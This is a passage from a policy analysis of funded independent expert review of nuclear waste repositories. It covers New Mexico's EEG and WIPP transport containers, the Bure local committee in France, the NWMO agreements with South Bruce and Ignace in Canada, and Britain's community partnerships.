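EEG's dispute with DOE over transport lasted longer. DOE expected to send about 24,000 shipments to WIPP over 20 years. The NRC's rules required two separate layers of containment for most shipments with more than 20 curies (a unit of radioactivity) of plutonium, and most WIPP shipments would exceed that. In 1978 Sandia National Laboratories, working for DOE, designed a container called TRUPACT-I with only one layer of containment. It also had filtered vents that were always open, which the NRC prohibited.

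DOE could legally certify its own containers if they were as safe as the NRC's rules required. It argued that a second layer would leave less room for waste, so trucks would make more trips, which would cost more and cause more deaths in ordinary traffic accidents. *Containment Analysis of TRUPACT-I* (Warrant, Nelsen and Woolfolk, 1986) offered a way to show that one layer was enough, by calculating how much radioactivity the container could carry without exceeding the release limits, given how much its seals and filters let through.

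In 1982 a review panel convened by Sandia had warned that the design did not meet the rule and advised the designers to find out early whether they could get an exemption. Sandia's reply in January 1983 only restated that the container would have a single layer. EEG knew of neither document until 1985, when DOE cited them in a draft safety analysis. In July 1985 DOE issued an order that let one of its own offices grant the exemption.

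*Adequacy of TRUPACT-I Design for Transporting Contact-Handled Transuranic Wastes to WIPP* (Channell, Rodgers and Neill, 1986) estimated that 12 accidents would release radioactive material over the life of the project, compared with 0.02 if the container had double containment. The size of each release was much less certain. For the most severe accidents, two other studies assumed releases 2 to 500 times larger than the project's own analysis did. EEG recommended redesigning the container with double containment and no open vents.

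Physical tests also raised doubts about the first design. Romesberg and Hudson of Sandia report in *Impact, Puncture and Thermal Testing of TRUPACT-1* that a full-scale prototype did not maintain containment after a thermal test. Sandia then changed the design and found no detectable leaks when it tested the new features in an open fire.

When it became clear that the NRC would not certify TRUPACT-I, DOE asked the Department of Transportation to approve it instead. New Mexico's governor and four of its members of Congress wrote to oppose the request. In 1987 DOE agreed with the state to use only NRC-certified containers, and Congress later required this by law. EEG had supplied the technical case, but it had no power to stop DOE, so the politicians' support was probably essential.

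The replacement, TRUPACT-II, was a cylinder with double containment. Neill and Chaturvedi say that it was cheaper to make and that a truck could carry 42 drums in the new containers, up from 36. But the inner vessel made the container heavier, and NRC staff calculated in 2002 that TRUPACT-II could carry up to 36 per cent more weight without it.

The NRC staff made that calculation in support of a proposal to abolish the rule on double containment. One of their arguments was that workers received extra radiation while handling the inner vessel. DOE's consultants put the extra dose at 1,100 to 1,600 person-rem, a unit that adds up the doses of everyone exposed, over some 57,000 packages. By then EEG could compare this with nearly four years of shipments, as Channell and Anastas (2003), in *A Rationale for Maintaining the Double Containment Requirement for Plutonium Shipments*, did:

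- consultants' lowest estimate, for the inner vessel alone: 1,100 ÷ 57,000 ≈ 0.019 person-rem per package
- measured dose at WIPP, for all waste handling: 2.226 ÷ 3,180 = 0.0007 person-rem per package

The estimate for one part of the job was therefore about 28 times the measured dose for all handling at WIPP. The estimate also covered loading at the sites that sent the waste. EEG had no dose records for that work, so one of its scientists watched a crew load a container at Hanford in Washington State. Leak-testing the inner vessel kept a worker next to it for less than three minutes. EEG calculated that the inner vessel would reduce total exposure because its steel shielded drivers and people along the roads. This work did not secure double containment permanently, and by 2007 DOE was preparing to use TRUPACT-III, which Channell and Anastas had listed as a single-containment design.

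### Waste before proof

From 1982, DOE wanted to place some waste in WIPP before showing that the repository met the long-term standards. It described the plan as research, a demonstration of operations, or both, and the proposed quantity fell from 200,000 drums in 1982 to 100 in 1993. EEG reviewed the plan in 1989 and found too little justification for it. DOE abandoned the plan in October 1993, after pressure from EEG and other reviewers. The first waste arrived in March 1999, after the EPA had certified the repository.

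EEG also examined equipment that a review of long-term safety would normally ignore, and published a series of reports on the hoist that lowers waste down the shaft. Neill and Chaturvedi say that DOE responded by modifying valves, changing the design and inspecting the hoist daily instead of yearly. DOE also replaced air monitors after EEG studied how salt dust affected them. These accounts come from EEG itself, which had reason to stress its influence, but the changes are specific enough for others to check.

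### How the funding ended

DOE's five-year contract with EEG, starting in fiscal year 2000, provided slightly more than $1.5 million a year, according to the Las Vegas Sun's *Officials point to cuts in New Mexico's funding* (2004). The group said this was too little, and DOE raised the amount to $2 million in 2002. In April 2003, DOE told EEG to expect $918,000. After some argument, DOE paid $1.6 million for that year and let the group keep its staff by borrowing from its 2004 allocation. DOE then set the 2004 allocation at $1.5 million. EEG still had the staff for a $2 million budget, and it could pay them only until the end of April 2004.

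DOE blamed fiscal mismanagement by EEG, according to *DOE Threatens to Cut Funding for Independent WIPP Oversight Group*, an article on an advocacy group's website. EEG had kept more staff than its final budget could support, but DOE had agreed to the borrowing that made this possible.

Activists suspected that DOE wanted to silence a critic. At the time, New Mexico was resisting DOE's proposal to bring highly radioactive tank sludge to WIPP, and the EPA's first five-yearly recertification of the repository had begun. EEG had also criticised a senator's proposal to end the state's power to inspect waste containers. The timing is suggestive, but the activists said they were speculating.

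New Mexico's governor, Bill Richardson, a former head of DOE, and two of the state's members of Congress defended the group but could not save it. Congress had authorised EEG without giving it a separate line in the budget, so DOE could decide how much to pay, whereas Congress itself set Nevada's grant. In the 1981 agreement, DOE committed to help the state obtain resources but evidently did not guarantee any particular sum.

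### A standing team and hired consultants

James Channell wrote EEG's first study of transport accidents in 1980 and was still writing about transport for the group in 2003. Few consultants on yearly contracts could have followed an argument for that long. In a conference paper, *The EEG response to the repromulgated standard and compliance process*, the group attributed its influence to "technical competence and continuity". The container dispute supports this, because EEG could hold DOE to a 1980 promise to follow the NRC's transport rules.

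A permanent team can also collect its own data. EEG began measuring radioactivity in the air, water and soil around WIPP in the mid-1980s, more than a decade before the first waste arrived, so that it could recognise any later contamination. It opened a radiochemistry laboratory in Carlsbad in 1993. But it still depended on DOE for information about DOE's designs, as the late discovery of the 1982 panel's report shows.

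EEG's willingness to accept the site and drop the dissolution theory probably made its criticism more credible, and may also have made WIPP easier for New Mexico to accept. The Center on Global Energy Policy (2025) notes that the state never firmly opposed the repository, and that both Republican and Democratic administrations renewed WIPP's permit. Many other things could explain this, including that WIPP's waste is less radioactive than the waste DOE planned to put in Yucca Mountain.

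A permanent team depends more on a single funder than a consultant does, because a consultant who loses one client may find another. EEG had one subject and one funder, which was also the organisation it reviewed. EEG remained free to publish to the end, but this could not protect its budget.

Later reviews of WIPP have been narrower. In 2007 PECOS Management Services, a private firm working under an "independent oversight" contract, produced *Review of the TRUPACT-III Type B Shipping Package*. Under a 2016 settlement with the state over alleged permit violations, DOE also pays for an outside review of environmental compliance every three years. The most recent is the *Third Triennial Review Final Report*, completed in July 2025.

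EEG's last project was a workshop in March 2004 on whether WIPP could take some of the tank waste at Hanford. Funding ran out before the group could write a report on the workshop. When DOE again proposed in 2013 to send some of that waste to WIPP, Channell and George Anastas, who had run the workshop, compiled a summary of it themselves.

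## France: expert studies commissioned by the local committee at Bure

France plans to put its most dangerous radioactive waste in a repository called Cigéo, 500 metres down in a layer of clay near the village of Bure, in the east of the country. The state agency Andra is in charge of the project and received permission in 1999 to build an underground laboratory there. A local committee attached to the laboratory has hired outside experts several times since 2003. The committee has no standing team of scientists like New Mexico's EEG, and it has no veto like that of a Swedish host municipality. Its clearest achievement is a borehole that Andra drilled at the committee's request.

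### A committee that includes Andra

A 1991 law on radioactive waste research required every underground laboratory to have a local information and monitoring committee. The committee at Bure had 93 members, according to *Local independent expertise as a mechanism of influence on national policy processes* (Baudé and Hériard Dubreuil, 2005). At least half had to be local elected representatives. The others included members of parliament, farmers' unions, business chambers, state officials, environmental associations (some of them opposed to the laboratory) and Andra. The prefect of Meuse, who represents the central government in the department, chaired the committee. *Décret n° 2007-720 du 07/05/07* (Journal officiel, 2007) later revised the rules on membership and procedure.

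The 1991 law let the committee hold hearings and commission approved laboratories to check Andra's work. It could also put questions to the National Assessment Commission (CNE), a twelve-member panel appointed by parliament and the government to evaluate research on the waste.

At first the state paid for the committee through Objectif Meuse, a public body that also supported local development, so the committee competed with other local uses of the money. At a 2005 seminar, one participant said the departmental council considered the committee useless, wanted it dissolved and hoped to receive its budget. The state and the waste producers now share the costs, but the size of the budget and the share spent on experts are unclear.

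### One bidder, twice

In September 2001, the president of an association of local politicians opposed to the laboratory proposed that the committee's executive discuss an outside review. A working group then wrote the specification. The reviewers were to judge whether Andra's research programme was rigorous and complete, and to recommend any further research it needed.

Bidders had to cover a wide range of sciences and be totally independent of French nuclear operators. The only bidder was the Institute for Energy and Environmental Research (IEER), an American organisation. The committee accepted its bid unanimously in May 2003, then discovered that it could not sign the contract because it was not a legal person. Objectif Meuse had to issue a new call for tenders under its own name. It first changed its rules, at the request of committee members, to let them form a majority on the selection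 panel. IEER was again the only bidder, and repeating the call caused a six-month delay.

The project's director described the team and its criteria in a slide presentation, Makhijani (2005), *Évaluation du programme de recherche de l'ANDRA concernant le site de Bure*. The nine-person team mainly asked whether Andra's programme would allow valid scientific judgements about the site, and took its criteria from a French safety rule. The rule's dose limit was 0.25 millisieverts a year, about 18 times the dose corresponding to Sweden's risk limit. Using the French rule meant the team did not have to judge how strict the limit should be. IEER also declined from the start to say whether Bure was a suitable site.

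Andra was not a party to the contract but agreed to cooperate. IEER wanted a contact person for each of seven technical fields. Andra named one person for all of them, and every document had to pass through the committee. IEER asked for three more months and blamed this arrangement for the delay.

The committee sent IEER's draft to Andra, the regional industry and environment directorate, IRSN (then the state's expert institute for nuclear safety) and two experts whom the committee and IEER had chosen together. This was a sensible check on a review by a sole bidder, but it would have been stronger if IEER had not helped pick two of its own reviewers.

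IEER presented the final version of its *Examen critique du programme de recherche de l'ANDRA* (2004) to the committee on 13 January 2005. IEER's main conclusion was that nobody could yet judge whether a repository at Bure was feasible. It found that Andra used state-of-the-art techniques in some fields but that the programme had gaps or weaknesses on several points. It also complained that the programme was not transparent enough for outsiders to form an independent opinion on many aspects of it in the time available.

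### How Andra and Parliament responded

Andra called most of the recommendations pertinent and said that its work programme included about two thirds of them. That is a high share for an outside review, but Andra may have already planned some of that work.

The review carried political weight because it came near the end of the 15-year research period set by the 1991 law, after which Parliament would decide what to do next. At a parliamentary hearing in January 2005, none of the invited speakers mentioned IEER's work in their presentations, but committee members, local politicians and campaigners then used it to question them. In April the committee's executive adopted a motion, still subject to a vote of the full committee, asking Parliament not to authorise a repository in 2006.

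Two members of parliament, Christian Bataille and Claude Birraux, had meanwhile reported on the research for Parliament's technology assessment office. They wrote that IEER specialised in plutonium and nuclear proliferation, and that these had little to do with the safety of an underground laboratory. They questioned the contract's price and the tendering procedure, and accused the committee of long serving only as a platform for opponents.

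The first criticism carries limited weight, since IEER had assembled a team of nine for the job. The last criticism fits poorly with the unanimous vote to hire IEER by a committee whose members represented many different interests. On the main technical point, Bataille and Birraux nearly agreed with IEER. They thought the experiments at Bure would have run for too short a time by the end of 2005, and suggested continuing them for five more years.

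In 2006 Parliament chose reversible deep disposal for the most radioactive waste but postponed authorising a repository. IEER's review was only partly responsible for this caution. A fatal accident at the site in May 2002 had stopped work for nine months, so Andra's shortage of data was obvious even without the review. There is clearer evidence that the review gave local people technical questions to put to national experts in public.

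### Warm water below the clay

By the end of 2005, the committee was preparing a more detailed study of geothermal energy. Water in deep rock can be warm enough to heat buildings. If the rock below Bure were a good source of warm water, people in the distant future might drill through the repository to reach it, much as oil drillers might drill through WIPP, a nuclear waste repository in New Mexico.

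In its siting guide, the regulator told Andra to avoid areas whose underground resources might be of exceptional interest. Andra argued that the ground is warm everywhere, so the test was whether Bure's geothermal potential stood out from that of other places in France. IRSN (2023) explained that shallow geothermal systems reach only about 100 metres, far above the clay, and do not affect the repository's safety.

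Less was known about the deeper rock, and the existing data came from boreholes drilled between 1956 and 1994. The committee asked for a new borehole, as the government confirmed in its answer to a question in the Assemblée nationale. Andra drilled one to 2,000 metres in 2007. The committee's request was not the only reason for the borehole, which served several purposes, including study of the clay itself.

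From the results, Andra concluded that Bure's geothermal potential was about average for Europe and that the site was therefore no more likely than any other to attract drilling. In 2010 the CNE agreed that the resource was unattractive under current technical and economic conditions. But it based this more on the modest temperature and on doubts about whether operators could pump the used water back into the rock than on how much water the rock could yield.

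The CNE's qualification matters because the repository has to work for hundreds of thousands of years, and better pumps or more expensive fuel could change the economics of geothermal drilling within a few decades. However, the rule concerns exceptional resources, and a site can be worth drilling without being exceptional. Andra and its critics could therefore accept the same measurements and still disagree about whether geothermal drilling was a serious risk.

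The committee had another firm, GEOWATT AG, review the work in the last 300 metres of the borehole, the part that mattered for geothermal energy. GEOWATT worked from documents that the committee's secretariat forwarded in batches. A reviewer in this position can check how Andra carried out and interpreted a test, but cannot repeat it. Nye County in Nevada had more control because it drilled its own holes, but it also needed far more money.

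### The same institute again

Andra next had to choose a smaller zone for detailed investigation within the wider area where it considered the laboratory's results valid. The committee hired IEER to examine both the laboratory research and the evidence for that wider area. *Examen Critique du Programme de l'Andra sur les Recherches Effectuées* (Daemen, Danko and colleagues, 2011) came out in March and was corrected in April. Four of its six authors had belonged to the first team.

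Andra replied in November with a 49-page technical document (Andra, 2011). A detailed written answer is useful to a committee without decision-making power because later reviewers can test it, but it is not evidence that Andra accepted the criticism.

Committee members had said in 2005 that it was hard to find a qualified organisation that had never worked for Andra or another French nuclear operator. Research on deep repositories is a small field, and implementers fund much of it. A stricter definition of independence left the committee with fewer candidates who knew the French programme. Rehiring IEER avoided some of this difficulty, and its experts did not have to learn the subject from scratch. It also made the committee heavily dependent on one adviser, whose second review built on its first.

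ASN, the regulator at the time, acknowledged the problem in general terms. It considered a more diverse supply of nuclear expertise essential if local committees were to consult experts whom neither the operator nor ASN used. It also encouraged operators to give committees early access to files, since experts need time to read them.

The committee could attract more bidders by accepting experts who had previously worked for Andra, provided they disclosed it and had no current contract. It would then have to decide how much past work was too much. Its strict rule was easier to defend in public, but it left the committee no choice between bidders and made it easy to complain that the winner specialised in something else.

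### Explaining the findings without a vote

The review of clay, heat and groundwater had to be understandable to non-specialists, such as mayors and farmers, to be useful to them. The committee had prepared for this by appointing a scientific secretary at the end of 2001 and training members in subjects such as geology and groundwater movement. It asked IEER to add a summary to each chapter, and the secretary condensed the draft for all the members. In July 2005 the committee sent a leaflet and a newsletter to people across Meuse and Haute-Marne.

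The leaflet caused a long argument over how to report the members' reactions, including Andra's. Because the committee included supporters, opponents and the implementer, it was easier for members to agree to commission a study than to agree on what the study meant.

The committee also had no vote on the repository and no mandate to speak for the area nationally, so its members could speak only for themselves at the parliamentary hearing. Some members felt abandoned by local politicians, who might have carried the findings further. Unlike Swedish councillors, who had to prepare for a decision of their own, the members at Bure could only try to influence what others decided.

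In written answers to questions from a December 2025 webinar, the committee said its experts' influence was hard to assess (CLIS de Bure, 2026). It disagreed with a participant's suggestion that neither Andra nor the regulator ever took IEER's work into account, and gave the example of combining deterministic and probabilistic approaches. A deterministic calculation uses one chosen set of assumptions instead of many randomly drawn values, and using both approaches makes it easier to see which assumptions matter.

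This is a useful change of method, if IEER's advice prompted it. The committee did not say which review recommended it or whether others had asked for the same thing. There is also no clear sign that any of the commissioned studies changed the repository's physical design.

### The 2023 application and the 2026 inquiry

On 16 January 2023, Andra applied for permission to create Cigéo. The committee again turned to IEER, this time to review parts of the application. The committee has also said that many of its members still see a lot of uncertainty in the project, and that Andra's safety case has not removed all of it.

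ASNR's *Expert Opinion No. 2025-00056* (2025) describes a technical dialogue that the committee also organised with the national association of local information committees and the state's own experts. It took place while those experts were reviewing the application, so lay members could raise concerns before the official assessment was complete. ASNR (2025) devoted an annex of a later technical report to the dialogue. ASNR is the regulator formed in 2025 by the merger of ASN and IRSN, which left the committee with one fewer separate public body to consult. IRSN had been among the public bodies that commented on IEER's first draft.

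The dialogue probably gave members better access to the evidence than a consultant could, and it relied less on finding an unconnected expert. But the state's experts still did the analysis. Official evaluations could also reach the committee late. The CNE finished a report in June 2024 but released it only after presenting it to the parliamentary office in November, so the committee did not hear about it until the CNE gave a presentation in January (CNE, 2025).

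The regulator delivered its opinion on the application in December 2025. Campagne and Morand (2026), the independent guarantors of the public consultation, quote its conclusion in *Rapport final de la concertation continue* that the safety case was satisfactory for this stage, but that Andra would have to add to it before the repository could start operating. They had to finish their report in a hurry because the authorities had brought the public inquiry forward from September 2026 to May.

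The inquiry closed on 16 July 2026 after receiving 3,166 contributions, according to nuclear-news' *Cigéo Nuclear Waste Project Receives Favorable Opinion With Two Reservations* (2026). In August the inquiry commission supported the application, with two reservations about parliamentary oversight and reversibility.

The committee had its own objection to the term "reversibility". French law defines it as the ability of later generations either to continue with the repository or to reconsider earlier choices. The committee holds that geological disposal is inherently irreversible and that the real issue is retrievability, or whether the waste packages could be taken out again. It is hard to tell whether this argument influenced the inquiry commission, since the question had come up repeatedly in public debate since 2013.

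The inquiry was required before the government could authorise Cigéo (Boursorama, *Déchets nucléaires*, 2026). The official timetable puts that decision in 2027 and the first waste in 2050. After some years of pilot operation, Parliament would have to pass a law setting the conditions for continuing. By then, the committee would need experts who could judge records from a working repository, and few of the people who reviewed Andra's first research programme are likely to be among them.

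## Canada and Britain: expert advice paid for by the implementer

In Canada, the implementer pays for the advisers of the communities whose consent it wants, while in Sweden similar money goes through a state-run fund. Canada's nuclear electricity producers set up the implementer, the Nuclear Waste Management Organization (NWMO), under a 2002 law. NWMO has funded two Ontario municipalities, South Bruce and Ignace, to review its studies. South Bruce's reviewers found gaps in the evidence and a contradiction about faults in the rock, but on the whole they supported NWMO. Ignace signed a contract that obliges it to support NWMO in licensing, then used money from that contract to hire its reviewers. Britain's implementer also pays for the local partnerships that are considering a repository.

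### The South Bruce funding agreement

NWMO was looking for an "informed and willing host". By the end of 2012, 22 communities had expressed interest, and in 2020 NWMO narrowed the choice to the areas around South Bruce and Ignace. The Municipality of South Bruce said that its taxpayers could not afford the outside expertise needed to take part, and that its funding agreement with NWMO covered consultants to review the studies.

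NWMO and Municipality of South Bruce's *Amended & Restated Multi-Year Funding Agreement* (2023) is the sixth revision of a contract from July 2020. One of its stated purposes is to let the municipality "independently assess" the repository's benefits and impacts. The municipality had to submit a budget and work plan each October, and NWMO had to agree to both. The municipality also needed NWMO's approval to move C$25,000 or more between activities. NWMO paid quarterly, and an auditor chosen by both sides could check the accounts every year.

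Sweden's National Debt Office also approves municipal spending in advance, but unlike NWMO, it isn't trying to build a repository. Under the Canadian terms, NWMO could have refused to pay for a study that might embarrass it. It is unclear whether NWMO ever did, or what the reviews cost. The municipality's main consultant, the engineering firm GHD, had more than 70 specialists on its review team, so NWMO probably didn't keep the reviews small.

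### What GHD asked for

South Bruce and NWMO jointly wrote the rules for the reviews in June 2021. GHD was to be independent but also work "in a collaborative manner" with NWMO, and it sent its comments to both South Bruce and NWMO. It brought in other organisations as needed, such as the Radiation Safety Institute of Canada for a study of radiological safety (GHD, 2023).

The review closest to the safety case, *Confidence in Safety* (Boksman, Jasper and colleagues, 2024), made 38 comments on a draft report in which NWMO explained why it was confident in the South Bruce site. The most important concerned faults, which matter because water can move along them. The draft reported no faults within about 5 kilometres of the site, but NWMO's own study of a borehole there had identified two probable faults. They were in a layer above the one planned for the repository and may be harmless, but a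 council relying on the draft would not have known about them.

Other comments concerned claims that went further than the evidence:

- NWMO wrote that groundwater at different depths had different chemistry, but it presented only chloride measurements.
- It cited 45 years of low- and intermediate-level waste shipments as evidence about emergency planning for spent fuel, which is far more radioactive.
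- It expressed high confidence that the site could support construction, although it had no site-specific design.
- It expected too little sulphide in the groundwater to damage copper, but did not say how much would be too much.

GHD's 38 comments mostly asked NWMO to explain, cite or qualify what it had written, and none contains a calculation of GHD's own. On sulphide, GHD asked NWMO for the figure and whether anyone had done tests. Scientists in Sweden had argued about sulphide and copper for years, and a corrosion specialist might have proposed a figure or challenged NWMO's. The reviewers also noticed that a passage on South Bruce referred to Revell, the competing site near Ignace. This kind of review is useful to a council, but it is a much less severe test of a safety report than the accident releases New Mexico's EEG calculated itself.

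GHD discussed its first comments with NWMO in January 2024 and then revised them "where appropriate". The final memorandum doesn't show which comments GHD changed or dropped after hearing NWMO's answers. It is also unclear what NWMO changed in its report.

NWMO did supply more data. The memorandum, dated September 2024, still includes the complaint that GHD had received no results for groundwater or porewater (water held inside the rock). But GHD's *2024 Technical Peer Review Summary Report* (2024), finished two weeks earlier, lists such results for both deep boreholes among the documents GHD had reviewed. The complaint was probably left over from the earlier draft.

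### Support while data were missing

GHD watched some of the drilling, but NWMO had already planned the geological work when GHD arrived, so GHD reviewed no work plans. It could check how NWMO reported the results but had little influence over what NWMO measured. Nye County in Nevada, by contrast, drilled where DOE had little data.

In August 2024, GHD was still waiting for laboratory tests of the rock's strength and response to heat, and for NWMO's interpretation of a three-dimensional seismic survey. NWMO had not finished the model combining all the geological results. GHD said its understanding of the site was therefore incomplete, but it concluded that the work so far supported NWMO's confidence that it could build a safe repository there.

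GHD had given residents a firmer message that spring. It found no evidence that should keep South Bruce from going on to the next steps, according to CK News Today's *Peer review supports proposed South Bruce nuclear fuel storage DGR* (2024). The municipality's own announcement, *Community Liaison Committee learns about safety and natural environment studies*, cited GHD for the view that the completed studies showed a repository could be safely built and operated there. That is a much stronger claim than finding no reason to stop, which is compatible with waiting for more data. Residents had to read the technical reports to learn how much data was still missing.

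GHD also had a role in assessing whether residents were willing to host the repository. South Bruce hired a consultant for this assessment in 2021, and a GHD specialist presented the process to a local committee (CK News Today, 2021). A council that wants residents to trust a safety review would do better to have another firm measure their willingness, though GHD's second role doesn't mean that it softened its technical reviews.

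### Ignace's duty to support the project

Ignace, a small township in northwestern Ontario, signed the *Hosting Agreement* with NWMO on 18 March 2024, before deciding whether to host. It then agreed to host, and NWMO chose the site in November 2024.

The contract requires more than consent. The township must support NWMO in every regulatory process, write letters of support on request and speak for the project at hearings. It may not argue that a regulator should refuse NWMO an approval, or back a resident or another municipality that does. It may not publicly say that it doesn't support the project. Read literally, this last ban applied from the day of signing, although the contract clearly allowed the township to decline. The contract is due to run until monitoring ends, which NWMO expects in 2174, and the ban continues after that.

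Ignace can still criticise parts of the project. The contract protects statements that the township makes to an authority during a regulatory process and reasonably believes to be truthful. This allows for a technical review, but it doesn't cover telling residents or journalists that the township has changed its mind. Under the contract, Ignace must also keep its contractors, presumably including its reviewers, from doing anything that the township itself may not do.

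NWMO must show Ignace drafts of its main applications before submitting them, and the township then has 45 days to comment. NWMO decides what to change and must give reasons for rejecting a comment. The township may repeat a rejected comment to the authorities but may not go to court over it. If the township misses the deadline, it loses the right to raise issues directly related to those drafts. The drafts and the township's notes on them are confidential.

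The drafts also leave out much of what a technical reviewer would need. NWMO provides the main impact assessment documents without their technical appendices. The post-closure safety assessment is not on the list for advance comment, although the township's representatives can ask for a copy.

South Bruce accepted a similar duty in principle. Its council approved a 132-page hosting agreement on 1 May 2024, according to Sarnia News Today's *South Bruce signs Hosting Agreement with NWMO* (2024). The municipality told households in a leaflet that it would support NWMO in federal licensing but keep the right to express concerns about local matters.

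### What Ignace's reviewers asked for

Ignace announced in August 2025 that it had hired Hardy Stevenson and Associates, a consultancy whose team included a health physicist, a rock mechanics specialist and ecologists. The Township of Ignace's *Township Hires Professionals* (2025) confirms that the hosting agreement funds the firm's work and that the council and senior staff direct it. The mayor welcomed the fact that the firm had been involved with the project since 2010. The township had promised its support before this team started, so the team's reviews could improve the project but came too late to inform the decision to accept it.

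Hardy Stevenson and Associates' *Peer Review of NWMO's Response to the IAAC and CNSC Issues List* (2026) lists two goals for the review: to find ways to improve health, the environment and the economy for the people of Ignace, and to support NWMO in delivering a "world class" repository. The second goal would have been hard to reconcile with EEG's neutral position on WIPP.

The reviewers sent recommendations to the federal authorities in February 2026. In a letter that month, the Township of Ignace declared full support for the project and said that the council and its reviewers had gone over their observations with NWMO. In March, NWMO answered the authorities' summary of all public comments in 767 pages. About 80 per cent of these dealt with transport to the site, and the reviewers considered that information technically sound.

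The reviewers were less satisfied with what NWMO had written about the site itself. NWMO had not said whether it would take the fuel underground by shaft or ramp, or whether it would excavate with explosives or boring machines. It had also not provided the section they wanted on workers' health and safety, with accident scenarios such as a battery-powered vehicle catching fire. A study of radiation doses to transport workers left out the unloading of the fuel on arrival, and the reviewers recommended studying this in the impact assessment. NWMO deferred many of the design questions to the impact statement, a later and much more detailed document.

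These requests are sensible, and the township submitted them publicly. But after a high-level look at two assessments of radiation doses from transport, the reviewers decided they did not need to examine them in detail, because the software and assumptions seemed appropriate and the doses were far below the legal limit. That may well be right, but readers learn only that the reviewers saw no obvious problems.

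In May the firm proposed changes to the official guidelines for the impact statement, in *Recommendations for Amendments to the Tailored Impact Statement Guidelines* (2026). This was probably worth doing, since the guidelines determine what NWMO has to study.

### Does the money buy consent?

*Social License and Regulatory Integrity*, a submission to the federal assessment, summarises comments from opponents who called NWMO's payments "bribery" and mentioned a new fire truck for Ignace. Protect Our Waterways, an opposition group in South Bruce, argued that NWMO had designed the process to manage local opinion until a council majority voted yes. The contracts are better evidence for judging these accusations than either side's description of its motives.

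| | South Bruce funding agreement (2023) | Ignace hosting agreement (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the reviewers? | The municipality, within a budget and work plan that NWMO approves | The township |
| Who may publish? | The municipality, which put GHD's reports on its website | The township may send criticism to the authorities, but drafts and notes on them are confidential |
| What happens if the community says no? | The funding ends | NWMO pays $5 million if the township declines before site selection |
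| What happens if it opposes the project later? | The agreement ends once NWMO selects a site | NWMO may suspend payments until the township complies |

NWMO would have paid Ignace $5 million for declining, or $8 million if Ignace had agreed and NWMO had chosen another site. Ignace also earned $1.5 million for completing its decision process, whatever the answer, and another $500,000 for finishing by the end of June 2024. Rewarding speed does little to help a council that is waiting for technical advice.

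Saying yes was still worth far more. If the project runs to plan, Ignace will receive about $170 million in 2025 dollars, spread over some 80 years. Most of this is compensation and local investment. The payments meant to cover the township's participation, including its experts, come to $15.7 million:

15.7 ÷ 170 ≈ 0.09, or about 9 per cent.

If money swayed Ignace, it was probably not the money for reviewers. Compensation for a burden isn't necessarily a bribe, and Swedish and American hosts also expected economic benefits. In South Bruce, only a narrow majority of voters supported hosting in October 2024, despite years of NWMO funding and largely favourable reviews. That was far below the 77.3 per cent support that Hardy Stevenson and Associates report for Ignace.

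The contracts support a narrower criticism, that a council dependent on NWMO's payments has reason to be careful about what it asks its experts to look for. In South Bruce, NWMO could influence the scope of the review by approving its budget, and the municipality would have lost the funding if it had withdrawn. In Ignace, NWMO bought a promise not to oppose the project. If the township's reviewers found a serious flaw in 2035, the council could report it to the regulator but could not ask the regulator to refuse the licence. If the council asked anyway and lost the resulting dispute, NWMO could withhold all its payments, including the money for the reviewers.

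The payments for participation also shrink as the project advances. They average about $1.3 million a year from 2025 to 2031, when NWMO expects to apply for its first licences. Once fuel starts going underground, planned for 2043, they fall to $38,850 in most years until 2080, which would buy very little expert time. From 2081, the township gets about $104,000 for participation every fifth year and nothing in the years between. Ignace could also use some of its general operating payment, about $1.2 million a year, but that money has to cover the township's other needs too.

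People outside the two councils had less access to NWMO's money. One objector alleges in *No DGR in Northwestern Ontario* that NWMO refused to pay for a lawyer for residents near the site. If an implementer funds only the bodies whose consent it needs, opponents have to look for money elsewhere.

### Federal funding and the proposal of September 2026

Canada has public funding for expert advice. The Impact Assessment Agency of Canada and the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission (CNSC), the regulator, each run a participant funding programme for members of the public, Indigenous nations and organisations. At the CNSC, a committee separate from its staff reviews applications and recommends grants. The money can pay for experts to examine an applicant's documents. NWMO has no say in who receives it, and recipients do not have to support the project. But the grants are tied to particular proceedings,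 so they suit a group contributing to a hearing better than a municipality that wants advisers for decades.

The agency decided on 23 March 2026 that the repository needed a full impact assessment. Because it is a nuclear waste project, the law required the minister to refer it to a review panel. The panel would have given funded reviewers a public forum to question NWMO's evidence.

In September the federal government proposed designating the repository a project of national interest under the Building Canada Act, and it took comments until 26 October. We the Nuclear Free North (2026), an alliance opposed to the repository, says that designation would guarantee approval and bypass the impact assessment. It adds that, under the official notice, the evaluation used to set the government's conditions would exclude long-distance transport and long-term safety. The alliance has strong reason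 to describe the proposal unfavourably, and the CNSC would presumably still have to consider safety when licensing the repository.

Even on a milder reading, the proposal could weaken independent review. NWMO had told the authorities that it would use its impact statement to answer several questions from Ignace's reviewers. If the government dispenses with the assessment, NWMO may no longer have to write that statement, and the reviewers would need another way to get their answers. Groups without a contract with NWMO could lose more, because the agency's participant funding depends on an assessment taking place. Ignace would still have its hosting agreement and its paid reviewers, but it is not allowed to oppose the project.

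### Britain's community partnerships

In Britain the implementer is Nuclear Waste Services (NWS), a public body. It sits with councils and local people on the community partnerships that discuss a possible repository, and it pays the partnerships' running costs. The partnerships resemble the committee at Bure, which includes Andra, except that a British community must show it is willing before NWS can build. Government policy from 2018 also promised the partnerships access to independent experts, through learned societies, when a technical question is in dispute. This means NWS doesn't have to choose the experts who judge its work, but it suits single questions better than continuous scrutiny.

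The government funded an earlier partnership in west Cumbria from 2009 to 2012. The British Geological Survey had screened the area for plainly unsuitable rock, and the partnership commissioned independent geologists to check the result. Other geologists argued that the area was unsuitable, and councillors had to weigh that criticism before any new boreholes had been drilled to test it. The public money for advice evidently did not commit Cumbria County Council to agreeing, since the council withdrew in January 2013, which ended the search there.

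Parts of west Cumbria are the only areas left in the current search after Lincolnshire County Council withdrew. Cooper (2026) reports in *What next for UK's nuclear waste disposal plans?* that officials are considering rock beneath the seabed off the coast and land near Seascale and Haverigg. NWS recommended in May 2026 which community or communities should go on to deep drilling, but by late November the government had neither made a decision nor published the recommendation, so local advisers could not check the reasons for it. One Cumberland councillor feared that people would lose patience and leave the process.

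Choosing a site should take another 10 to 15 years, and the community must pass a test of public support, such as a referendum. The drilling will produce the first detailed evidence about the rock, which will create the first real need for experts who can examine NWS's interpretation of it.

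## What made funded review effective or ineffective

Funded reviewers have uncovered some technical problems and contributed to a few design changes. They did best when they could collect their own data or take their objections to a body with power over the implementer. The evidence that funding raises trust or acceptance is much weaker, because the communities that accepted repositories usually had other reasons to do so.

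The table compares the main arrangements. The sums are caps, averages or typical amounts from different periods, so they give only a rough idea of how much review each recipient could afford.

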